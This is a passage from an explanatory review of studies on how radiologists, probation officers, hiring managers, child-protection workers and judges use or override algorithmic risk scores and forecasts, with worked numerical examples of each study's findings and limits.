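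The clinical history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The algorithm used only the X-ray, so the history was private information. The history can matter a good deal because a cloudy patch on the lung might be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points towards pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely.

The algorithm was CheXpert, which researchers released in 2019 after training it on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. It gives a probability for each of several findings. The main analysis covers two broad findings, a cloudy patch in the lungs (airspace opacity) and an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

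Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case. They scored a finding as 1 (present) if the specialists' average probability was above 50%, and as 0 (absent) otherwise. A radiologist's error on a case is the gap between her probability and this score, so if she gave a 70% probability to a finding that the specialists judged present, her error was 0.3. The average error was 0.22.

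By this standard the algorithm had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Correctly combining its forecasts with the radiologists' own would have given an AUC of 0.88.

### Why the forecasts did not help on average

When the radiologists could see the algorithm's forecasts, the average gap between their probabilities and the algorithm's shrank by 18.3%. Their average error did not fall significantly, even though the algorithm was more accurate than most of them. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4.0%. Part of that small gain may come from the standard used to measure error, because the five specialists whose assessments set it also had the history.

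Gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the algorithm's probability was close to zero, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The forecasts also improved the accuracy of radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but reduced it for those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. The radiologists must have combined the algorithm's forecasts with their own incorrectly, because combining them correctly would not have produced such losses.

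To find out how, the researchers needed to compare the same radiologist's judgements of the same X-ray with and without the algorithm. At a Vietnamese hospital chain, 33 radiologists assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the algorithm's forecasts and then with them. The remaining 159 never saw the same patient twice, so the researchers could check that repetition did not explain the results.

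Agarwal and colleagues then trained a boosted-tree model to estimate the chance of a finding from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the algorithm's forecasts together. This estimate served as the correct combination. They compared it with what the radiologist actually reported once she had seen the algorithm's forecast, using the equation

log-odds with the algorithm = b × (evidence in the algorithm's forecast) + d × (log-odds without it)

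The evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the algorithm's forecast should multiply the odds. Someone who combines the two forecasts correctly has b and d both equal to 1. The researchers calculated the factor in two ways. The first, which is correct, allows for what the radiologist has already seen in the X-ray. The second treats the algorithm's forecast as unrelated to her own, a mistake called correlation neglect. The equation fitted the radiologists' answers much better with the second factor, and the estimated weights were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. So the radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence too little weight, and they also misjudged that evidence by ignoring its overlap with what they had already seen.

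The second mistake can move someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of all patients have a finding, the radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50%, and the algorithm gives 30%. Compared with the base rate, 30% looks like evidence that the finding is present, because it multiplies the odds by almost 4. But the radiologist has already seen the cloudy patch, and among patients she puts at 50%, a forecast as low as 30% might be half as common in those who have the finding as in those who do not. In that case, she should lower her estimate to 33%. A radiologist with the estimated weights raises it to 59%. Giving the mistaken evidence full weight would raise it to 79%, so her distrust of the algorithm reduces the error from double counting.

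The researchers sorted cases by how ignoring the overlap affects the algorithm's evidence. The table shows the change in average error when radiologists saw the forecasts; negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Observed change in error | Change with correct combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence looks no stronger than it is | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
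| Evidence looks too strong | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Evidence points the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. Correct combination would have reduced the average error by nearly 0.08, or about a third.

Simple disbelief does not explain well why the radiologists gave the algorithm little weight. Before they started, they read about how CheXpert performed against other radiologists and saw 50 examples of its output. In a survey afterwards, only 16% called it inaccurate. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the effects. The algorithm improved the performance of 48% of the radiologists, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones.

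### Giving each case to one or the other

A hospital that cannot train radiologists to combine the algorithm's forecasts correctly with their own could divide the cases instead. Agarwal and colleagues used the algorithm's forecast to work out which cases should go to the algorithm alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the forecast. The calculation depends on the cost of a radiologist's time, which they set at $10 a patient, and the cost of each kind of mistake. They estimated from the radiologists' treatment recommendations that a false positive is typically half as costly as a false negative, which implies treating a patient when the probability of disease is above one in three. They tried a wide range of values for the dollar cost of a false negative.

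For airspace opacity, the algorithm should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. At much higher costs, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, but in most of those they should not see the algorithm's forecast. Showing radiologists the forecast is rarely the best use of the algorithm. When the algorithm's probability is near zero, seeing the forecast makes radiologists more accurate, but it also slows them slightly, and the algorithm alone is still more accurate. When the probability is in the middle of the range, radiologists are more accurate than the algorithm, and seeing its forecast makes them less accurate.

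If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would be assigned to a radiologist working with the algorithm. The argument for dividing the work therefore depends on radiologists making mistakes that training or experience might reduce. The calculation also treats each finding separately, though a real X-ray can show several, and assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they did in the experiment. They might read a case differently if they knew it was sent to them because the algorithm's forecast was uncertain.

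CheXpert was seven years old by the time of the 2026 revision, and hospitals can now buy newer tools. A more accurate algorithm would strengthen the argument for letting it decide more cases alone, but radiologists would not necessarily get better at using it. In the model by Amin and colleagues, someone who double counts falls further behind the algorithm as it improves. Radiologists may also use such tools differently in routine care, where they choose their own pace and are liable for mistakes.

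### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Automation bias is the tendency to give an algorithm's output more weight than it deserves. Agarwal and colleagues found the reverse on average, but Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed that wrong suggestions can lead even experienced radiologists to make mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked on a standard scale. Each image came with a rating that was supposedly from an algorithm. The first ten suggestions were correct, to let the radiologists get used to the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

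| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the algorithm's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got fewer than half the cases right.

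The experiment shows that a radiologist reading a mammogram beside a wrong suggestion is not an independent check on it. A hospital that counts on radiologists to catch the algorithm's mistakes would do better to have them read the image before seeing its suggestion. The results don't show that the radiologists trusted the suggestions too much. Anyone who gives useful advice some weight will make more mistakes when the advice is wrong, and ten correct suggestions in a row were good evidence that the system was accurate. The results also don't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got right alone, because all of them had the suggestions.

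The two experiments are easier to reconcile if the weight people give an algorithm barely changes from case to case, as Balakrishnan and colleagues found for forecasts of product demand. A radiologist who moves moderately towards every forecast will move too little when it is right and too far when it is wrong. Researchers who test her mainly on mistaken forecasts will see automation bias, while those who compare her with a correct combination of her judgement and the algorithm's over many cases may find that she gives the algorithm too little weight.

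### 106 experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the accuracy of people alone, an algorithm alone, and the two together. The paper reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

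Compared with people alone, people with an algorithm did better by 0.64. Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse by 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. On average, then, an institution interested only in accuracy would have done better to pick the stronger forecaster and leave the other out. The experiments varied widely, however, and the result depended heavily on who was better to begin with:

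| Better alone | People with an algorithm, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| People | +0.46 |
| Algorithm | −0.54 |

One team's experiments show both patterns with similar algorithms and the same screen layout. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the algorithm 73%, and people with the algorithm 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the algorithm 73%, and people with the algorithm 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the algorithm.

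A simpler explanation requires no such skill. Suppose people always give the algorithm a weight of 0.3, and the correlation between their errors and the algorithm's is 0.2. If a person's typical error is 10 marks and the algorithm's is 15, the combined forecast has a typical error of 9.0, which is better than either alone. If the person's is 15 and the algorithm's is 10, the combined forecast's is 11.5, which is better than the person's but worse than the algorithm's. Someone who always leans towards her own view will do well when her view is the better one. The pooled results fit both explanations. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, an institution can let an expert who is better than the algorithm choose when to override it, but if the simpler explanation is right, her overrides might be no better chosen than anyone else's.

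Most of the 370 results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, where the average loss was 0.27. Tasks in which people created something, such as text or an image, had an average gain of 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Forecasting whether a defendant will return is much closer to the first kind of task. Showing people the algorithm's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference. Comparing the combination with the better of the two also slightly understates its performance, because when both are measured with some error, the higher measurement is more likely to be too high than too low.

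### Whether participants had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no way to learn when the algorithm was right. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. At least some participants learned the outcomes in only 10 of the 74 papers.

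Results were better in conditions with feedback. Compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the algorithm, people with an algorithm did worse by 0.17 without feedback and better by 0.12 with it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when participants also saw an explanation of the algorithm's output. They then did worse by 0.31 without feedback and better by 0.30 with it. An explanation may help only if people can check whether plausible explanations tend to accompany correct forecasts.

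This is a reasonable objection to the design of the experiments, but weak evidence that feedback would have changed the outcome. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as easier tasks. The estimate for feedback with explanations rests on 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In three studies, they could follow participants from case to case, and found that people learned to side with a more accurate algorithm when the cases contained usable signs of who was right, but not otherwise.

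They also point out that people learn little from feedback that is late, noisy or incomplete. A bail judge's feedback is always incomplete, so she could wrongly override recommendations to release for years without finding out.

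## Records of overrides in probation, hiring, child protection and radiology

Many organisations that use risk scores record both the score and what a professional then decided. These records show how professionals override scores in their normal jobs, over months or years in which they could learn when to trust the scores. They don't show what would have happened in the same case under a different decision, so researchers have to estimate this by comparing cases within the records.

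### Two risk levels for the same person

The comparison is simplest in probation. An officer completes a tool that assigns the person on probation a risk level, such as low or moderate, and the officer can then change that level. Researchers can later look up arrests and calculate one AUC for the tool's levels and another for the officers' final levels. If a person who was arrested and a person who wasn't have the same level, the AUC counts the pair as half a correct ranking.

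Suppose a tool puts 100 people at low risk and 100 at moderate risk, and police later rearrest 10 of the first group and 30 of the second. The AUC is 0.66. Suppose officers had moved 20 of the low-risk people up to moderate. If police rearrest 8 of those 20, the officers noticed something the tool missed, and the AUC rises to 0.72. If police rearrest only 2, the same share as in the whole low-risk group, the AUC falls to 0.63. The AUC stays the same if police rearrest 4 of the 20, which matches the rearrest rate for all 200 people. Officers can therefore pick out people who are riskier than others the tool rated low-risk and still make the ranking worse.

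The largest of these studies, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), examined how officers used the Post Conviction Risk Assessment with 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States after a conviction. The tool turns 15 facts about a person into a score from 0 to 18, then converts the score into one of four levels. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) did the same for a tool in Ontario. The table also includes two smaller Canadian studies, by Guay and Parent and by Schmidt and colleagues, which Cohen and colleagues summarise.

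| Population | People | Share overridden | Direction | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision | 259,571 | 10.6% | Nearly all up | Worse |
| Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94.1% up | Generally worse |
| Canada, on probation or released (Guay and Parent) | 3,646 | 6.5% | 61% down | Worse |
| Canada, young people (Schmidt and colleagues) | 388 | 74% for sexual offences, 42% for others | All up | Worse |

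Cohen and colleagues also describe a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, in which officers overrode 7% of the risk levels and the loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Overrides did not improve prediction in any of these studies.

### Precaution and judgement

The federal results combine two kinds of override. Nearly half of the overrides applied a policy on people convicted of sexual offences, and most of the rest were at the officer's discretion. The AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51 among people with a policy override, and from 0.67 to 0.63 among those with a discretionary one.

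The drop to 0.51 is weak evidence about officers' skill, because officers moved 93% of the people in this group to the highest level, and people at the same level can't be ranked against each other. Cohen and colleagues calculated the AUC only among people with overrides, so it also can't show whether the group as a whole belonged at the top. Rearrest rates are better evidence on that point. Police rearrested 13.8% of those whom officers had moved to the highest level under this policy. The study's regression implies a rate of about 37% for similar people whom the tool had put there.

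Despite that gap, the policy may not have been a mistake, because the officers may not have been forecasting rearrest at all. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten report in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* that the policy recommended starting such people at the highest level while an officer reviewed their case. Their study also counts an arrest for any new offence, so shoplifting weighs as much as sexual assault, which officers may care far more about preventing.

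Discretionary overrides are a better test of judgement. The table shows the share of people who were rearrested within two years. The first two columns of figures cover the same 13,228 people, grouped by the tool's level in the first and by the officer's level in the second. The last column, calculated from the study's regression, gives approximate rates for similar people whose level officers did not change.

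| Level | Overridden, by tool's level | Overridden, by officer's level | Similar people, not overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% | 17% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% | 27% |
| High | 18.8% (only 32 people) | 21.7% | 37% |

Officers moved about three-quarters of the low-risk people in this group up one level, to low/moderate. Police rearrested 7.6% of the people at that level after the overrides, compared with about 17% of similar people whom the tool had put there. But at each of the three lower levels, the people whom officers overrode were rearrested slightly more often than similar people they did not override. The officers may have noticed real signs of higher risk but raised people's levels too far.

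The reasons officers gave fit this explanation. The most common was substance abuse, which they cited in 25% of discretionary overrides even though the tool already counts it. Cohen and colleagues report that more than half of the reasons concerned facts already in the score, which they call double counting.

Other reasons had little to do with risk. Officers cited electronic monitoring in 9% of discretionary overrides, apparently because it takes more of their time. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023), a study of 15,744 adults in Québec, found that overrides were rare and concentrated in a few combinations of circumstances. Frechette and Lussier suggest that officers override when the tool's forecast doesn't seem to match what managing the person will require. Such overrides may reflect goals the tool leaves out rather than a forecast of rearrest.

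### When the override changes the outcome

The main weakness of these comparisons is that a higher risk level brings closer supervision, which can affect whether someone reoffends. Suppose the tool puts a man at low risk, with a 7% chance of rearrest, but his officer learns that he has started drinking again, which puts his real chance at 20%. She raises his risk level, sees him every week and gets him into treatment, and his chance falls to 7%. In the records, the tool will appear to have been right and the override unnecessary.

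Closer supervision can also have the opposite effect, because an officer who visits more often will discover more offences, which would make a needless override look justified. Cohen and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out arrests for breaking the rules of supervision, but an officer may also discover new crimes.

Cohen and colleagues respond to the first concern by noting that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. This doesn't answer the concern, because both figures describe the same people and the same arrests, so they would be equal however well supervision worked.

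Comparing people by the level the officer finally assigned is more useful, because people at the same level should receive similar supervision. Police rearrested 21.7% of those whom officers had moved to the highest level at their discretion, and about 37% of similar people whom the tool had put there. Closer supervision could explain this difference only if it worked much better for the people officers had moved, so officers probably overestimated how risky these people were. It is harder to tell whether they would have reoffended more often under the supervision given at their original level. If closer supervision prevented some offences, officers were right about more people than the arrest records suggest.

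In Guay and Parent's study, officers mostly lowered people's risk levels. Looser supervision could have made the officers seem less accurate by leading some of those people to reoffend, or more accurate by leaving some offences undetected. Only a comparison of similar people under different levels of supervision could separate these effects from the officers' accuracy.

### Managers who hire against a test

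In hiring, a researcher can compare managers rather than two levels for the same person. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test covered skills, personality and reactions to work situations, and rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruitment managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they liked.

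The firms mainly wanted workers to stay. The median worker left after 99 days, and the firms had paid for several weeks of training. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it while allowing for differences between places and dates. The test lengthened the average job by about 25%, or by 14% when the researchers counted only jobs that had already ended.

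Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers went against the test by grouping the applicants whom one manager considered at one site in one month. They counted an exception for every pair in which the manager hired the lower-rated applicant and not the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose six green applicants and four lower-rated yellow applicants compete for three jobs. A manager who hires two greens and one yellow has passed over four greens for the yellow, which makes four exceptions. If the manager had hired three yellows, each would have been chosen over six greens, making 18 exceptions. The manager's rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%, which is also the average in the study.

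The division makes managers with different applicants comparable, because a manager who has only green applicants or has to hire everybody can't make an exception.

Managers may make many exceptions because they have good private information and can often see that a yellow applicant is better than a green one, or because they are biased or too confident in their interviews. Their hires should stay longer in the first case and leave sooner in the second. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at whether managers with higher exception rates made better or worse hires than other managers at the same site with similar applicants.

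Managers who made more exceptions had worse hires. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. The researchers estimated that a firm whose managers were all in the tenth who made the fewest exceptions would keep workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were all in the tenth who made the most. Sites with more exceptions also gained much less from introducing the test.

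### Whether the managers wanted something else

People hired by managers who made more exceptions were no more productive, according to records of output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and any gain from a one-standard-deviation increase in exceptions was probably smaller than 2% of the normal spread in output between workers. It is therefore unlikely that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster work. They may have been choosing people for some other quality that the study didn't measure, such as accuracy or patience with customers.

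Some hires may also have been wrongly counted as exceptions. The records show who started work but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have gone against the test. The results held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely.

The green applicants might also have been unusually weak in the months when managers passed them over. Nobody knows how long rejected applicants would have stayed, but some applicants who were passed over got a job at the same site later. Greens who were hired later stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, though this estimate is imprecise. When a manager had hired a red applicant first, the greens and yellows hired later stayed 14% and 12% longer than the red applicant. If managers had made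 exceptions because they knew better than the test, the people they chose first should have stayed longer.

These checks are strong evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, at least for this kind of job. The study compares managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it doesn't rule out that a few well-founded exceptions are better than none. Hoffman and colleagues also note that the work was simple and that these managers rarely supervised the people they hired. A manager who works alongside her recruits has more chance to learn which of her exceptions were wrong.

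### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault let researchers see what professionals do when a score is wrong. Workers at the county's child protection hotline decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to "screen in", or send for investigation. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from the home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. The score is the highest result from either model for any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, a "mandatory" flag appears, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the call out.

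For some time after the launch, the software wrongly read some entries in the county's records as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what they had done.

Workers screened in 66% of the calls that carried a mandatory flag, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators who visited the families in these calls offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15% of the others. Calls that should have carried the mandatory flag were about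 equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

The workers took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after its launch, but the share they investigated among calls that warranted a mandatory flag rose from 58% to 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the family's records, which were correct, and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Workers trained with the score from the start might rely on it more. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found some evidence for this at a child abuse hotline, where less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior staff who had worked without them. Within a few years, an agency with high staff turnover may therefore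 lose its ability to catch such faults.

The families affected by the fault differed from the rest, however, because reading an entry as zero makes a difference only if the family has something on record. In a second paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared calls with the same correct score, allowing for the type of allegation, the worker and the time of year. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. If workers had simply corrected for the fault, and the affected calls had otherwise been like the rest, the odds would have been equal. The affected calls were probably more serious in ways not reflected in even the correct score. So in some cases where workers seemed to have detected the fault, they may just have been responding as usual to a worrying call.

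The same analysis suggests that the flag itself had some influence. When the fault removed a mandatory flag, the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower than expected from the displayed score alone.

The Allegheny evidence supports letting people correct a broken algorithm. It is often read as support for overrides in general, but it is much less informative about overrides of an algorithm that works, because the researchers judged the workers' decisions mainly by how well they matched the correct score. A worker who always agreed with that score would do well on this measure but add nothing to the score.

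### A smaller racial gap

Critics of the Allegheny tool worry that it reproduces racial differences in the county's records. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in was 9% under the workers and would have been 20% under the algorithm.

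A blog post with the same title by the research group GroupLens (2022) gives an example of how this could happen. One worker checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents were abusing drugs, and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the present. If old convictions are more common in the records of Black families, partly because of past policing, a worker who disregards them will narrow the gap.

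Careless decisions can also narrow the gap, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions are better. Suppose the algorithm alone would screen in 60% of Black children and 40% of white children. If workers followed it in half of all calls and tossed a coin in the other half, they would screen in 55% and 45%. The gap would fall from 20 points to 10, but more children of both races would be wrongly screened in or out. Whether the worker was right to disregard the prison term depends on whether old prison terms still predict harm to children, which can't be learned by comparing screen-in rates. The size of the algorithm's gap is also hypothetical, because the tool makes no decisions and the researchers had to assume a decision rule for it.

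Studies disagree on whether disparities shrank after the county introduced the tool. Fogliato and colleagues also found smaller disparities in the workers' decisions than the algorithm alone would have produced, but no change from the period before the tool. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both screening and removals from home. Its analysis of error rates suggests that children of both races benefited. This is better evidence of improvement than a narrower gap alone, but it concerns the effect of giving workers the score, not the effect of their overrides.

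### Fewer rejected alerts in radiology

Records covering several years can show whether people change how they use an algorithm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a US hospital system that introduced an algorithm for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that kills more than 30% of untreated patients. Radiologists look for the clot in hundreds of cross-sectional images per scan. When the algorithm detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

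The study covers 117,063 scans from before and after the launch, which took place at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. With the algorithm in place, radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected about 30% of the positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They overruled 2% to 3% of negative results throughout.

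The radiologists may have learned from experience. A radiologist who rejects an alert may hear later that the patient did have a clot, and after a few such cases she will look harder at the highlighted area. Or they may have deferred more as they got used to the alerts, which is known as automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both explanations, and add that hospitals may give radiologists reasons to agree with the algorithm whatever they believe, since missing a clot it had flagged could lead to legal claims.

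The rejection rate alone can't distinguish these readings. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 alerts are false. In the first year, radiologists reject 300 of 1,000 alerts, of which 80 are false and 220 are real clots. Later they reject 120 of 1,000, or 12%. If 80 of those are false and 40 are real clots, the radiologists have learned to reject far fewer real clots without accepting more false alerts. If 10 are false and 110 are real clots, they miss half as many clots as before, but they also give blood thinners, which can cause bleeding, to 70 more people without clots.

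Telling these cases apart requires knowing which patients really had a clot, but the study has no independent diagnosis for most of them. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose first alert a radiologist had rejected, the radiologist and the algorithm both found no clot on the second scan in 65% of cases, and both found one in 31%. This is only weak evidence that most rejections were correct, because the percentages appear to describe only a few dozen patients, patients who return for a second scan are not typical, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

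The other outcomes are also inconclusive. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the launch and 10.3% after, and death rates stayed about the same. Better and worse diagnoses could have cancelled out, and because most patients had no clot, even a useful improvement might barely affect overall mortality.

There is some evidence that not all radiologists became steadily more deferential. The median radiologist's rejection rate for the algorithm's positive results fell from about 20% to zero. Among the radiologists who rejected the most, at the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% in the first year to 30% by the second, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then returned to their own judgement.

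A rejection rate of zero can arise by chance rather than blind acceptance, because many radiologists read few of these scans. A radiologist with the median workload of about five scans a month would see roughly seven alerts in a year. Even if she rejected 12% of alerts on average, she would have about a 40% chance of rejecting none in a given year. The highest rejection rates are unreliable for the same reason.

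During the study, the developer also improved how the alerts appeared on radiologists' screens, and five of the eight sites started using the algorithm only in July 2020 or later. Part of the decline could therefore reflect a better display or a different mix of radiologists. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered launch and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate whether the algorithm made diagnoses more accurate.

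## Natural experiments in courts and hospitals

When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court, a problem known as selective labels. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new way of making decisions come from decisions made the old way. Natural experiments can recover some of the missing outcomes.

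### Outcomes that nobody observed

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released (15%) fail, meaning they miss court or commit a new offence. To evaluate her overrides, a researcher can ask what would have happened if the court had released the 800 people with the lowest risk scores. Both policies release the same number of people, so any difference in failures comes from whom they release.

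| | The 800 lowest scores | The 200 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 700, of whom 91 failed | 100, of whom 29 failed |
| Judge jailed | 100, outcome unknown | 100, outcome unknown |

The judge and the algorithm agree on 700 releases but disagree about two groups of 100. The judge released the high-scoring group, of whom 29 failed, and jailed the low-scoring group. Her overrides reduced failures only if more than 29 of the people she jailed in the low-scoring group would have failed if she had released them.

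The records alone put only loose bounds on the algorithm's failure rate. Its 800 releases would have produced 91 failures (11.4%) if none of those 100 people had failed, and 191 (23.9%) if all of them had. The judge's 15% lies between the two, so the records don't show whether she did better or worse than the algorithm.

A researcher who fills the gap with the outcomes of released people who had similar scores assumes that the judge had no useful private information. Of the 700 low-scoring people she released, 13% failed, which suggests that 13 of the 100 she jailed would have failed had they been released. That would make 104 failures in all, fewer than her 120. But if she jailed those 100 because they had told the police they would leave the state, perhaps 40 of them would have failed, and her overrides prevented 11 failures on balance.

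### Strict and lenient judges

Many courts assign cases to judges by rota. If the assignment is random, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, so researchers can use a lenient judge's records to see what happens to the kind of people a stricter judge would have jailed.

Suppose a second judge hears 1,000 similar cases. She releases 760 of the 800 people with the lowest scores, and 103 of them fail. Only 40 outcomes in this group are missing, so the failure rate for all 800 must lie between 12.9% and 17.9%. This range is 5 percentage points wide, down from 12.5, and still includes the first judge's 15%. If a judge released all 800, the rate could be measured exactly.

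If no judge releases everyone in the low-scoring group, researchers can extrapolate from the rates of different judges. The first judge released 87.5% of the group, and 13.0% of those released failed. The second released 95%, and 13.6% failed. A straight line through these two points gives a failure rate of about 13.9% if everyone is released, or 111 failures among the 800. About 20 of the 100 low-scoring people jailed by the first judge would then have failed, fewer than the 29 failures among the people she released in their place, so her overrides would have done more harm than good. Real studies fit the line to data from dozens of judges.

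The answer depends on the line staying straight. It may not, because even lenient judges may jail a few people who are almost certain to fail. If 30 of the 40 low-scoring people jailed by the second judge would have failed, the rate for the whole group is 16.6%, and the first judge's overrides did help. The line's shape matters less the closer the most lenient judges come to releasing everyone.

Researchers must also assume that a judge affects failures only by releasing or jailing people. If the second judge orders supervision that prevents some failures, her records will understate how often the same people would fail if the first judge released them. Comparing failure rates is also a fair test only if judges are trying to prevent the failures that researchers count.

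### An algorithm compared with New York's judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency to compare New York City judges with a boosted-tree model that the judges never saw. Part of their method avoids guessing at missing outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 144 fail, while a stricter judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000 and 120 fail. The algorithm chooses the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 for jail. All 900 outcomes are on record because all 900 defendants were released. If 40 of the 100 chosen for jail failed, the remaining 800 had 104 failures, 16 fewer than the stricter judge's 800.

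This method works only for policies that would jail more people than the court's lenient judges do. Evaluating a policy that would release people whom even those judges jail requires some assumption about what those people would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues simulated several release policies under different assumptions about how unrecorded facts influenced the judges' decisions.

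In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, but violent and other offences also fell. The same policies could reduce racial disparities.

Judges made their most serious mistakes with the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of the 1% whom the model rated most likely to fail, and more than half of those released missed court. The extra defendants whom stricter judges jailed came from across the range of predicted risk. If these judges had made the same forecasts as the model and only set a lower threshold for jailing, they would have jailed the riskiest of the remaining defendants first.

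The simulated gains are for an algorithm that makes every decision by itself, so they don't show what would happen if judges could override it.

### Overrides by 62 judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main results as the published abstract. The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

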